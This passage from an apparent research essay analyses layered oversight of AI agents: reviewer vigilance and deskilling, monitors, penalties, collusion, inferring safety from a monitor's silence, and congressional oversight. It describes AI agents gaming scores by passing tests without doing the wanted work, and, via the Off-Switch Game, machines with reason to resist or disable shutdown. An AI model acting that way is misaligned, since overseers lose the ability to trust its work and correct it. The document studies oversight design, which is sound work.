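where π is the probability that the AI fails, γ is the rate at which skill erodes and φ is the rate at which people learn. As failures become rarer, the required share rises. With the values of γ and φ that Singh and colleagues use in an illustration, it is 57% when the AI fails 45% of the time and 97% when it fails 2% of the time. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, applies the formula to two occupations and obtains 75% for software development, with an assumed failure rate of 30%, and 92% for radiology, with a rate of 10%.

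In Gan and Gan's model, however, a firm acting in its own interest involves its workers less when it expects fewer failures. The firm may also be discouraged from building workers' skill because they can take it to another employer, although a firm that cannot compete on wages might build more skill to attract good workers.

These results assume that people learn nothing from working alongside an AI that never fails. Singh and colleagues also consider the case where people learn by being involved while the AI is working properly. With the same values, the required share is then 37.5%, however reliable the AI is. Which assumption fits a reviewer depends on whether carefully reading a sound proposal teaches them anything about recognising a bad one.

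The best-known evidence of skill loss is the 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and an AI system may mark suspected growths on the screen. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after statistical adjustment, but seasonal variation could still have contributed. Bauer notes that other researchers have disputed the causal interpretation and that the paper carries a correction.

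A newer trial in Norway found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
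| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but the trial could not show that the improvement lasted, partly because some of them performed very few procedures in the last phase.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is uncertain enough to allow a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Polish study also measured doctors who were still using AI in other procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They also cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was marking growths.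 Doctors who had only got into the habit of searching less might recover much faster than doctors who had forgotten what to look for.

There is also evidence that AI can prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. Singh and colleagues cite an experiment in which programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library were worse at reading and debugging code without help. In another, school students who had used an unrestricted AI tutor scored lower after losing access to it than classmates who had never had one. When a company hires new reviewers to watch an already reliable agent, their failure to learn the skill may be a bigger problem than the loss of existing skill.

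Planted errors could provide some of the missing practice. If finding one teaches a reviewer as much as a real failure does, planting errors in 5% of actions lowers the required share in Singh and colleagues' formula from 97% to about 90%. But a reviewer who has to take over from a failed agent also needs to be able to do the work, which is a different skill from finding errors. For practice at the work itself, Singh and colleagues point to institutions that require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they may use it.

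## Superiors who can step in: authority, penalties and commitment

The monitor discussed so far makes no choices, but a manager in its place would decide how closely to look, when to step in and whether to record the reviewer's miss. A company makes similar decisions when it sets up an automated monitor. Reviewers who can predict these decisions will adjust their vigilance accordingly.

### Formal and real authority

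Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board and may in turn approve whatever their divisions propose. A superior who knows little about a proposal often does best to approve it, since her own choice could turn out worse. The better-informed subordinate then has real authority.

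In their model, a subordinate looks for a good project among several that seem alike, some of them very bad. He learns which is which with a probability e that depends on his effort. His superior also investigates. Her probability of becoming informed is written β here because it plays the same role as the monitor's catch rate. If she is informed, she overrides him and picks her own favourite project. If only he is informed, he proposes his favourite and she approves it.

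The subordinate gains v when his favourite goes ahead. His effort matters only if the superior is uninformed, so a little more of it raises his expected gain at a rate of (1 − β)v. If effort costs him ke²/2, he chooses

e = (1 − β)v/k

This is the reviewer's formula with v in place of psL. The subordinate works less when his superior is more likely to be informed, because an informed superior decides without using what he found.

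The superior gains V from her own favourite and, on average, a fraction α of V from her subordinate's. Before her own costs, she expects βV + (1 − β)eαV. If v/k is 0.8, as psL/k is in the running example, raising β slightly from zero lowers her expected gain whenever α is above 0.625. So close supervision can hurt a superior whose subordinate wants nearly the same things as she does, but it helps one whose subordinate's preferences differ more from hers. When α is 1, the model gives the same figures as the running example, in which the reviewer and the company agree on which actions are harmful and differ only in how much they lose.

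### What a manager gains by being busy

Suppose a manager replaces the monitor and checks what the reviewer has approved. She cares about the company's whole loss, and full effort would cost her $20 per action. Her cost, like the reviewer's, rises with the square of her effort. The two choose their effort at the same time.

| Manager's cost of full care | Manager's catch rate | Reviewer's vigilance | Share of errors both miss | Company's loss plus manager's effort, per action |
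|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 17% | 0.67 | 27.8% | $6.11 |
| $40, because she is busier | 6% | 0.75 | 23.4% | $4.84 |
| She never looks | 0 | 0.80 | 20.0% | $4.00 |

The manager does better when checking is harder for her, because the reviewer then expects less help. She would do best never to check, but a promise not to check would not be credible. If the reviewer believed her and caught 80% of harmful actions, she would still find it worthwhile to check lightly and catch 10% of the rest. The reviewer would foresee this and reduce their vigilance to 0.72, which would give her reason to check more, and these adjustments would continue until both reached the levels in the first row of the table.

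Aghion and Tirole argue that a heavy workload makes such a promise believable. They call a firm overloaded if one more employee would lower its profit, assuming nobody changed their behaviour. In their model, the best size for a firm is always an overloaded one, because employees show more initiative when their boss has less time for each of them. They add in a footnote that the boss would be better off committing to play golf than hiring too many employees, but nobody would believe that she would stay on the course when work needed her attention.

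Aghion and Tirole did not test the model with data, and noted that real authority is hard to measure. For example, counting how often a superior overrules subordinates leaves out the proposals they never made because they expected her to refuse.

### Why a promise not to step in is hard to believe

Even a busy manager may happen to notice a harmful action that the reviewer has approved. If she lets it through to protect her reputation for not interfering, the company loses $1,000. That reputation saves the company $2.11 per action, the difference between the first and last rows of the table. Keeping her promise therefore saves money overall only if it keeps the reviewer vigilant for at least another 470 actions or so.

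If harmful actions were a thousand times rarer and a thousand times more damaging, every expected loss in the example would stay the same. But stepping in once would save $1 million, and it would take about 470,000 actions for the reputation to be worth that much. The more serious the possible harm, the less reason a reviewer has to believe that a superior who sees it coming will do nothing. Most people would also not want her to keep a promise to do nothing.

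A superior could make the narrower promise to overrule subordinates only in important matters, and Aghion and Tirole suggest that one who deals with many subordinates over time can build a reputation for this. Such a reputation might keep a reviewer careful about minor actions, but the reviewer would still expect the manager to step in on dangerous ones, where care is most valuable.

A threat to punish the reviewer may be no easier to believe. In *Arm's Length Relationships*, Crémer (1995) showed that when information about an employee's performance is easier to get, incentives can weaken because the employer's threats become less credible. Suppose the company says that it will dismiss any reviewer who lets a harmful action through. If it can easily learn that a particular reviewer is able and was unlucky, it will want to keep them. An able reviewer who expects this has less to fear from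 a miss. This differs from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which the superior does harm by learning enough to take over the decision.

Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, describes the general problem as how to stop an employer from showing mercy when mercy is also profitable. A contract that prescribes a punishment often fails because both sides would rather renegotiate it when the time comes to punish. Small, routine penalties are probably more credible than dismissal because the company loses little by imposing them.

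### Correcting the error or reporting the miss

Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of tax inspection and embezzlement, in which more checking makes people behave better. In those models, everyone knows in advance what counts as wrongdoing, and the inspector can measure and punish it. In their own model, a superior who checks more makes the subordinate's work matter less to the outcome, which weakens the subordinate's incentive to do it.

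A backstop for AI oversight can work in either way. So far, the monitor has blocked each harmful action without any consequence for the reviewer. Suppose that it also reports who approved the action, and that the company charges this reviewer a penalty F. The reviewer's expected cost per action is then

p(1 − e)[(1 − β)sL + βF] + ke²/2

A miss now costs the reviewer sL if the monitor fails and F if it works. The best level of vigilance is

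e = p[(1 − β)sL + βF]/k

If F is below sL, a better monitor still lowers vigilance, because the reviewer loses less by being caught than by causing harm. If F equals sL, the monitor has no effect on vigilance. If F is above sL, a better monitor makes the reviewer more careful, until vigilance reaches 1. In the running example, sL is $40. The table shows vigilance and, in brackets, the share of errors that both layers miss.

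| Monitor's catch rate β | No penalty | F = $20 | F = $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 (30%) | 0.60 (20%) | 0.80 (10%) |
| 0.9 | 0.08 (9.2%) | 0.44 (5.6%) | 0.80 (2%) |
| 0.99 | 0.008 (1.0%) | 0.40 (0.6%) | 0.80 (0.2%) |

With a $40 penalty, a monitor that catches half of the reviewer's misses cuts the share that gets through from 20% to 10%, instead of raising it to 30%. Each miss costs the reviewer $40 whether or not the monitor catches it, so their total cost, including effort, is still 48 cents an action, the same as when working alone.

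In the monitoring experiments described earlier, individual feedback helped keep partners vigilant without any fine, so a record of each miss may be enough for some reviewers.

The right penalty depends on the monitor. With a 90% monitor, full vigilance is efficient, and achieving it requires a penalty of about $51. With a 99% monitor, the efficient level of vigilance is only 0.2, which requires a penalty of less than $10. A $40 penalty would then raise the reviewer's vigilance to 0.8, and effort and expected losses would together cost 36 cents an action, compared with 20 cents with no penalty. A company that upgrades its monitor should therefore also reconsider the penalty.

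### What penalties cost

Before penalising a reviewer, the company has to establish that each recorded miss was real. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. In 10,000 actions, a reviewer with a vigilance of 0.8 misses 40 harmful ones, and the monitor catches 36 of them. It also blocks about 98 harmless actions that the reviewer was right to approve. If the company penalised the reviewer for every block, nearly three-quarters of the penalties would be undeserved.

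Penalties for misses also encourage reviewers to reject too much, since a reviewer who rejects everything never misses anything. Suppose wrongly rejecting a harmless action costs the company $5, and the monitor catches 90% of errors, so approving a harmful action costs the company $100 on average. The company would want the reviewer to reject only actions with at least about a 5% chance of being harmful. But a reviewer who loses $40 for a miss and nothing for a wrong rejection will reject at the slightest doubt. Charging the reviewer $2 for each wrong rejection would correct this, because the two penalties would then be in the same ratio as the company's losses. However, someone would have to examine the rejected actions too, to find the wrong rejections.

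A third drawback is concealment. Suppose the reviewer realises, after approving an action, that it was harmful. Staying silent costs the reviewer (1 − β)sL + βF on average. Admitting the mistake costs F, if the company treats an admission like any other recorded miss. Staying silent is therefore cheaper whenever F is above sL. For example, with a 50% monitor and a $60 penalty, staying silent costs $50 and admitting the mistake costs $60. So any penalty large enough to make the reviewer more careful than they would be alone also gives them a reason to hide mistakes. The company can remove that reason by charging less for mistakes that reviewers report themselves.

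People may also withhold information before anything has gone wrong. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate can share information that makes his superior's investigation easier. He withholds it if he expects to gain more from making the decision himself than from leaving it to a well-informed superior. This is more likely when their goals differ widely, which is also when the superior most needs the information.

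The company may also be unable to collect a large penalty, and rewarding accuracy instead is expensive when errors are rare. Rasmusen describes another option, paying employees more than they could earn elsewhere so that they fear dismissal.

### When the overseer protects the overseen

A report is useful only if the person who makes it is honest. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) analysed an employer who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. In his main example, an engineer tests a sample of the worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty, while the employer sees only that the pieces have arrived. If the employer can observe every payment, they can easily solve the problem by paying the engineer a fixed wage, so that the engineer has no reason to lie, and basing the worker's pay on the report.

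This solution fails if the worker can secretly reward the engineer. Both are better off if the engineer hides the faults and they split the pay the worker would have lost. The employer then learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to hire the engineer. The engineer becomes useful again if the employer can later observe something that depends on quality, such as customer complaints, and links the engineer's pay to it.

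Tirole expected most of these secret rewards to be favours rather than money. He cited the sociologist Michel Crozier's 1963 studies of two French state organisations as evidence that such coalitions exist. In those organisations, foremen usually sided with their workers and gave managers little reliable information about their workshops. Tirole's theory also offers a reason why organisations bring in outside consultants, move officials between posts and limit middle managers' discretion. *Preventing Collusion Through Discretion* (1996) argues, however, that giving middle managers more discretion can prevent collusion between them and line workers, at least when the collusion harms the organisation and the parties have different information.

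The same thing could happen between two human reviewers. Suppose the company charges the first reviewer $40 for each miss that the second reviewer reports. The second reviewer can instead hand the action back privately, which saves the first reviewer $40 and earns the second a favour. If both come to expect this, the second reviewer only corrects errors and no longer reports them. When the second reviewer catches half of the misses, the first reviewer's vigilance falls from 0.8 back to 0.4. Reviewers cannot trade favours with an automated monitor whose log they cannot edit, which is one advantage of using a machine as the backstop.

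Supervisors can also agree not to monitor at all. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. The counterpart in AI oversight might be a reviewer who belongs to the team that built the agent and approves its proposals without checking them when the team has a deadline. The reviewer doesn't need to file a false report, so the company would have to notice that the checking had stopped.

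### When a rescue makes people more careful

In some models, a backstop makes people more careful even without a penalty. *Bank bailouts* (Cordella and Levy Yeyati, 2003) studies banks that expect the central bank to save them. If the central bank commits in advance to rescue banks only under certain conditions, such as a severe economic downturn, this creates a "value effect" that reduces risk-taking by more than moral hazard increases it (Levy Yeyati and Cordella, 1999, an earlier version of the paper).

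Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, explain the mechanism with the example of an airline passenger. Someone on a plane that is likely to crash has little reason to watch their cholesterol, but a parachute gives them a reason to choose a healthier meal. A bank likewise has little reason to screen its borrowers carefully if a recession or another bank's collapse will probably ruin it anyway. A rescue policy that protects it from these outside dangers makes careful lending more worthwhile.

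Their model has two banks, each with the same kind of effort cost as the reviewer. A promised rescue protects each bank from the other's failure, but it also lets the owners of a failed bank keep a share of the profit they would have made by succeeding. If the other bank's level of care stays the same, the promise makes a bank more careful when the chance that the other bank would bring it down exceeds this share. For example, if the other bank fails 20% of the time and half of its failures would spread, that chance is 10%. The promise increases care if the owners of a rescued bank keep less than 10% of that profit, and reduces it if they keep more.

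These results are theoretical, and other assumptions reverse them. In a model by Cordella, Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, banks can also choose how much capital to hold, and public guarantees then always lead them to borrow more and take more risk. A backstop may still be worthwhile even if care declines. In a model by Gete and Melkadze (2020), banks borrow more heavily when their country has access to a lender of last resort, but crises are milder, and the country is better off overall under the parameters used.

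The mechanism does have a counterpart in oversight. Suppose the reviewer's $40 is a share of a team bonus, which the whole team loses if any harmful action gets through. If failures elsewhere cancel the bonus half the time, the reviewer's vigilance can protect it only in the other half, so that vigilance falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A monitor that stops 90% of those other failures, but does not cover the reviewer's own misses, raises vigilance to 0.76.

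If the monitor covers both, it also makes the reviewer's misses matter less, as usual. It can then make the reviewer more careful only if other failures would cancel the bonus more than half of the time. If they would cancel it exactly half of the time, the monitor always lowers vigilance, and a 90% monitor reduces it to about 0.08. If they would cancel it 90% of the time, the reviewer is nearly as discouraged as the airline passenger, and a 50% monitor raises vigilance from 0.08 to 0.22.

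A company with otherwise reliable safeguards should therefore not expect a general backstop to make its reviewers more careful. A monitor for problems that no reviewer could catch, such as a series of actions that look harmless individually, is more likely to do so. None of the experiments described earlier tested this.

### Who makes the company check

Penalties and investigations of recorded misses work only if the company wants good oversight. Rahman's scheme for testing a monitor with planted faults likewise needs an employer who wants to run the test. But the company may bear only part of the damage, in which case it has the same kind of moral hazard towards the public as the reviewer has towards the company. Suppose each harmful action costs the company $1,000 and people outside it another $9,000. With a 99% monitor, the company wants a vigilance of only 0.2 and sets a penalty of about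 $10. If it counted everyone's losses, it would want full vigilance and set a penalty of about $50.

Owners may also leave the checking to each other. Aghion and Tirole consider a firm with several equal owners, each of whom gets only a fraction of the benefit of investigating. With the quadratic effort cost used here, adding owners makes it less likely that any of them is informed. Aghion and Tirole also cite the legal view that a principal with the power to intervene should be liable for harm when the subordinate cannot pay. Such liability would make the company count losses it now ignores.

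Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks how much checking of AI agents the owners of firms would pay for in a competitive economy. Each firm gives computing capacity to an AI agent that values both the firm's profit and a score it can earn without doing useful work. A coding agent, for example, might use some of its capacity to pass tests without producing the software the firm wanted. As agents across the economy divert more capacity this way, a shared loss that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely.

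Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, which makes the score harder to earn. They have a selfish reason to buy some, because diverted capacity costs them profit. But each firm is too small to noticeably affect the common risk, so its owner ignores the protection verification gives others.

Pinter finds that this does not necessarily lead owners to buy too little verification. When all firms verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms compete for the same workers, and wages rise. This makes useful work less profitable, so verification achieves less than each owner had expected. Without the common risk, people would be better off if all firms verified slightly less than they choose to. But extra verification also makes losses less likely when the risk is present, so it could leave people better or worse off overall.

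The model's result is clearer when firms fund verification by spending less on AI capacity. If all firms shift a little money from capacity to verification, useful output stays about the same at first, because better control makes up for the smaller capacity. Agents divert less, the common risk falls, and people are better off.

The practical importance of this is uncertain. Pinter obtained rough parameter values by asking four language models, which is weak evidence. With the models' central estimates, agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss within a year is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The benefit of the shift also depends on firms making it together. Each owner has already chosen the mix of capacity and verification best for their own firm, so none gains by moving first.

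## What a backstop's inaction says about safety

Most of the time, a backstop does nothing. People who conclude from this that whatever it let pass is safe are assuming that it would have acted if there had been danger.

### Silence in Bayes' rule

So far the reviewer has usually checked first. Suppose instead that the monitor examines each action as the agent proposes it, and the reviewer then decides, knowing whether the monitor intervened. As before, 2% of actions are harmful. The monitor intervenes in 95% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 actions.

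| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor intervenes | 190 | 196 | 386 |
| Monitor stays silent | 10 | 9,604 | 9,614 |
| All actions | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,614 actions on which the monitor stays silent, 10 are harmful, so silence lowers the risk from 2% to 0.10%. This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence. If the monitor intervenes in a fraction q of harmful actions and a fraction f of harmless ones, the risk that remains after silence is

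p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The monitor's silence multiplies the odds of harm by (1 − q)/(1 − f), its rate of silence on harmful actions divided by its rate of silence on harmless ones. Here the ratio is 0.05/0.98, or about 1/20, so the odds against harm rise from 49:1 to about 960:1. If the monitor intervened equally often in harmful and harmless actions, the ratio would be 1 and the reviewer would learn nothing from its silence.

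Absence of evidence can be evidence of absence, despite the saying that it is not. The philosopher Elliott Sober's *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009) uses the same kind of ratio to measure the strength of evidence. Its central example is the search for fossils of intermediate forms. Finding one is evidence that two species share an ancestor, so failing to find one must be some evidence that they do not. That evidence is very weak, because few organisms leave fossils and the search would probably have failed either way.

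Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, explains why the first step always holds. The risk before the monitor's response is known is a weighted average of the risk after an intervention and the risk after silence. In the example, these are 49% and 0.10%, and their weighted average is 2%. If an intervention raises the risk, silence must lower it, though perhaps by a negligible amount.

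Sober also discusses observation selection effects, in which the method of observing limits what anyone could have observed. In one of his examples, a net with a wide mesh brings up only large fish, whatever the lake contains. Similarly, a monitor that scans only payments will never report a harmful change to a database, so the lack of such reports is no evidence that databases are safe.

### When the backstop leaves dangers to the reviewer

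A monitor may also detect a danger without intervening. Its designers might have set it to intervene only in clear or urgent cases, because each intervention delays work and a reviewer can handle the rest. This is deference, in which one layer holds back because another is expected to act.

Suppose the monitor still detects 190 of the 200 harmful actions but leaves half of those 190 to the reviewer. It now stays silent on 105 harmful actions, the 95 it leaves and the 10 it misses. The risk after silence is 1.08%, ten times as high as before, although the monitor detects as many harmful actions. If it left all 190 to the reviewer, the risk after silence would be 2.04%, slightly higher than with no monitor, because it would then intervene only on harmless actions.

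Deference does little harm if the reviewer does their job. For simplicity, assume the reviewer, who is less capable than the monitor, also misses the 10 actions that the monitor misses.

| What the monitor and the reviewer do | Risk after the monitor's silence | Risk after silence that the danger is also unhandled |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor never defers | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| It leaves half to a reviewer who handles 90% of them | 1.08% | 0.20% |
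| It leaves half to a reviewer who handles 30% of them | 1.08% | 0.79% |

The final risk is 0.20% if the reviewer checks carefully, but rises to 0.79% if the reviewer relaxes. The monitor's silence gives the reviewer a reason to relax, because checking seems less worthwhile when the reviewer expects the monitor to catch dangers. If the reviewer takes silence to mean a risk of 0.10%, careful checking seems pointless. But the monitor is silent about half of the dangers it detects only because its designers counted on a careful reviewer. Both layers may therefore let a danger through, each because the other was expected to stop it.

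The running example shows how this can happen even if both sides calculate sensibly. Suppose an intervention costs the company $400 in delay, and a harmful action that gets through costs $1,000. It is then worth leaving a danger to the reviewer only if the reviewer will catch it more than 60% of the time. The reviewer still bears 4% of the loss. Two arrangements are stable:

1. The monitor intervenes in every danger it detects. The reviewer has nothing useful to find and does not check.
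2. The monitor leaves every danger to the reviewer. The reviewer knows this and catches 78% of the dangers the monitor detected, which is enough to justify the monitor's restraint.

The disaster occurs when the reviewer acts as if the first arrangement were in force while the monitor follows the second, because then nobody checks anything and all 200 harmful actions go through. The reverse mistake only wastes effort.

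A reviewer may be able to tell which arrangement is in force from the monitor's past interventions, but not from its failure to intervene on any one action. About half of the interventions concern harmful actions under the first arrangement, and none do under the second. A reviewer who sees only false alarms should therefore ask whether someone has told the monitor to leave the harmful actions for them to handle.

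### Silence from several layers

Silence from several layers is much stronger evidence of safety than silence from one, provided the layers do not defer to each other and their errors are independent. Suppose 2% of actions are harmful, and two monitors each intervene in 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, regardless of what the other does. Both stay silent on only 0.25% of harmful actions. The risk that an action is harmful is about 1 in 960 after silence from one monitor and about 1 in 19,000 after silence from both. However, using both monitors instead of one raises the share of harmless actions interrupted from 2% to about 4%.

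If each monitor leaves half of the dangers it detects to others, the risk when neither raises an alarm is 0.58%. A single monitor that never defers would provide better evidence of safety than these two together. If the second monitor misses whatever the first one misses, the absence of an alarm from the second provides no further evidence of safety.

Counting how many layers approved an action can therefore badly mislead people, as it did the lead pilot in the friendly-fire case described earlier. The radar crew's silence would have been strong evidence that the helicopters were not American only if the crew had been sure to speak up if the helicopters were American.

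### When silence lasts too long

A run of days without an intervention can be a sign that the monitor has stopped working, since a broken monitor never intervenes. In the example, a working monitor intervenes in 3.86% of actions, counting false alarms, so the chance that it stays silent on 100 actions in a row is only about 2%.

Suppose the company initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the monitor is broken. After 100 actions without an intervention, that chance is 34%, and after 200 it is 96%. The risk that an action the monitor allows is harmful therefore rises from 0.12% for the first action to about 0.75% for the hundredth. A safer agent would not fully explain the lack of interventions, because even if the agent never proposed anything harmful, a working monitor with a 2% false-alarm rate would intervene at least once in 87% of 100-action runs.

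False alarms have some value because they show that the monitor is running. A company that tunes its monitor to eliminate them needs another way to check whether the monitor still works.

A monitor's silence can be useful even if it proves little about the agent. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence of evidence counts only when people strongly expected to find some. Scientists who study the distant past often draw on the absence of evidence they had little chance of finding. Brewer argues that this is legitimate because it gives them a framework for investigating the other assumptions their hypothesis depends on. This does not make weak evidence stronger, but a company that treats a long silence as a reason to examine the monitor is using it much as Brewer recommends.

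### A machine that waits for permission

In the cases so far, a person interprets a machine's silence. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines the reverse, in which a machine interprets a person's silence, and when the machine would have a reason to let the person switch it off. A machine with a fixed goal usually has a reason to prevent this, since it cannot achieve the goal while off.

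In the game, a robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, where U may be negative. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it does not know U. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off (worth zero), or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

If the human always makes the right decision, the robot never does worse by waiting. It can infer that the action is good if the human does nothing and bad if the human switches the robot off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

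Suppose an action has a 98% chance of being harmless and earning $30, and a 2% chance of being harmful and costing $1,000. Acting at once is worth $9.40 on average ($29.40 − $20). The table shows what the robot would gain by waiting for different people.

| The human's behaviour | Average value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Stops every harmful action and no others | $29.40 | $20.00 |
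| Stops 80% of harmful actions and no others | $25.40 | $16.00 |
| Stops 8% of harmful actions and no others | $11.00 | $1.60 |
| Approves everything | $9.40 | $0 |
| Stops half of all actions at random | $4.70 | −$4.70 |

The 80% and 8% figures are for the reviewer in the running example, first working alone and then with a 90% monitor. If waiting costs $2, the robot should consult the reviewer who works alone and bypass the one with the monitor. A relaxed reviewer therefore catches fewer errors and also gives the robot less reason to ask.

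A reviewer's inaction is also weaker evidence of safety when the reviewer is careless. If the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, their inaction lowers the probability that an action is harmful from 2% to 0.41%. If they catch 8%, it lowers the probability only to 1.84%. A robot that assumes its reviewer is careful would treat a careless reviewer's inaction as approval. A reviewer who approves an action because the robot is usually right provides no new evidence that the action is safe.

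Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for people who make mistakes. Suppose the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of acting at once and switching itself off, is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action proceed, and E[π′] is the average rate at which this probability rises as the action becomes more valuable. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's interventions are not random. It grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow the value of the action. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the interventions were random.

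A robot should not always wait for a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler would press an off switch for a bad reason or no reason. Designers could make a robot wait more often by making it less certain of what people want, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

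These results assume a particular kind of belief and a particular pattern of human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both assumptions and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. A larger limitation is that the game is played once, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about the human's wishes another way, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

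The game also makes the human's silence unusually easy to interpret. The robot announces its plan, the human has time to respond, the switch works, and the human can't expect anyone else to intervene. Silence is harder for an AI agent to interpret when its reviewer counts on a later monitor, because the reviewer may let an action through without having formed any view of it.

### Control or neglect

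Political scientists have long disagreed about the US Congress, a backstop that seems to do very little. Congress gives federal agencies wide powers and is supposed to oversee them, but its members rarely hold hearings, often approve budgets and appointments with little discussion, and may know little about what an agency does. Many observers concluded that the agencies were out of control.

Weingast and Moran (1982), in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, pointed out that infrequent hearings can also mean that Congress controls agencies effectively. If an agency knows that Congress will punish it for disobeying, it will obey, and Congress will seldom need to act. They called hearings and investigations a "club behind the door", which Congress needs to use less the more effective it is. Few hearings are about as likely under effective control as under neglect, so counting hearings cannot show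 which is occurring.

They therefore looked for evidence on which the two theories make different predictions. If Congress is in control, an agency's decisions should change when the preferences of the politicians overseeing it change. They tested this on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. They measured preferences by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal campaign group, gave each senator. Between 1964 and 1976, the FTC brought a larger share of its cases under a newer consumer-protection law on lending, and a smaller share under an older law that protected small businesses, when the subcommittee overseeing it had higher scores.

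Weingast and Moran also reinterpreted the FTC's most famous crisis, in 1979, when Congress held hostile hearings and began to restrict the agency. They argued that the FTC had been doing what its former overseers wanted, and that the new ones used the hearings to reverse course. Most of the subcommittee's members had changed after the 1976 election. Between 1977 and 1979, its average score fell from 57 to 26, while the average for the whole Senate fell only from 46 to 38. Critics, by contrast, saw Congress's actions as a belated response to an agency it had ignored for years. A fuller version of the research appeared as *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983).

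McCubbins and Schwartz's *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) offered another reason why Congress might look idle. They distinguished "police patrols", in which Congress examines agencies itself, from "fire alarms", in which it relies on others to complain. According to Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, one of a set of anonymous notes by graduate students, they argued that Congress prefers to let third parties do the watching under established rules. Congress could then be passive and still have control. But a lack of complaints implies that all is well only if someone would have noticed a problem, been able to complain and expected Congress to respond.

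The last of these is doubtful. Wikisum's *Moe*, another of the student notes, summarises the political scientist Terry Moe's 1987 critique of the theory that Congress is in control. Moe argued that the theory explains how Congress could control agencies but doesn't establish that it does. Members of Congress respond to alarms that matter to voters and ignore others, which leaves agencies free within limits that nobody has measured. The threats are also weaker than they look, because a new law is hard to pass and cutting the budget of an agency that enforces a law too weakly would weaken enforcement further.

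Moe also disputed the evidence from the FTC. He argued that President Nixon had changed the agency by appointing two successive chairmen to clear out staff who owed their jobs to political connections, and that Congress played little part. If so, the agency's decisions and the subcommittee's preferences may have moved together for some reason other than congressional control. Weingast and Moran's test was better than counting hearings, but a correlation in one agency was not enough to show who controlled it.

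Later research suggests that Congress was never as inactive as it seemed. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) used new data on many kinds of oversight and found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Congress had seemed inactive partly because scholars looked only at hearings and investigations. In *Congress in the Administrative State*, Feinstein also argues that oversight significantly affects how agencies behave and that scholars have too often overlooked it.

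How much we can infer from a legislature's inaction may also depend on politics. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that committees can use oversight to impress interest groups and constituents, often after a group has complained about an agency's decision. Silence from a committee that would gain from exposing a problem is better evidence that it found nothing wrong than silence from a committee that would gain nothing. A company could apply the same idea to its own reviewers. When the team that built an agent doesn't object to a proposal, its silence is weaker evidence of safety than silence from a team with no stake in the agent.

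### When a court refuses a case

The US Supreme Court says that others should not read anything into its inaction. A party that loses in a lower court can ask the Court to review the decision, and the Court can refuse without giving a reason. In *United States v. Carver*, it stated that a refusal "imports no expression of opinion upon the merits of the case".

Justice Felix Frankfurter explained the rule in *Maryland v. Baltimore Radio Show* (1950). A Baltimore court had fined radio stations for broadcasting material about a man in custody on a murder charge. Maryland's highest court reversed the convictions on constitutional free speech grounds, and the Supreme Court refused to review that decision. Frankfurter wrote that the refusal meant only that fewer than four justices had thought review desirable.

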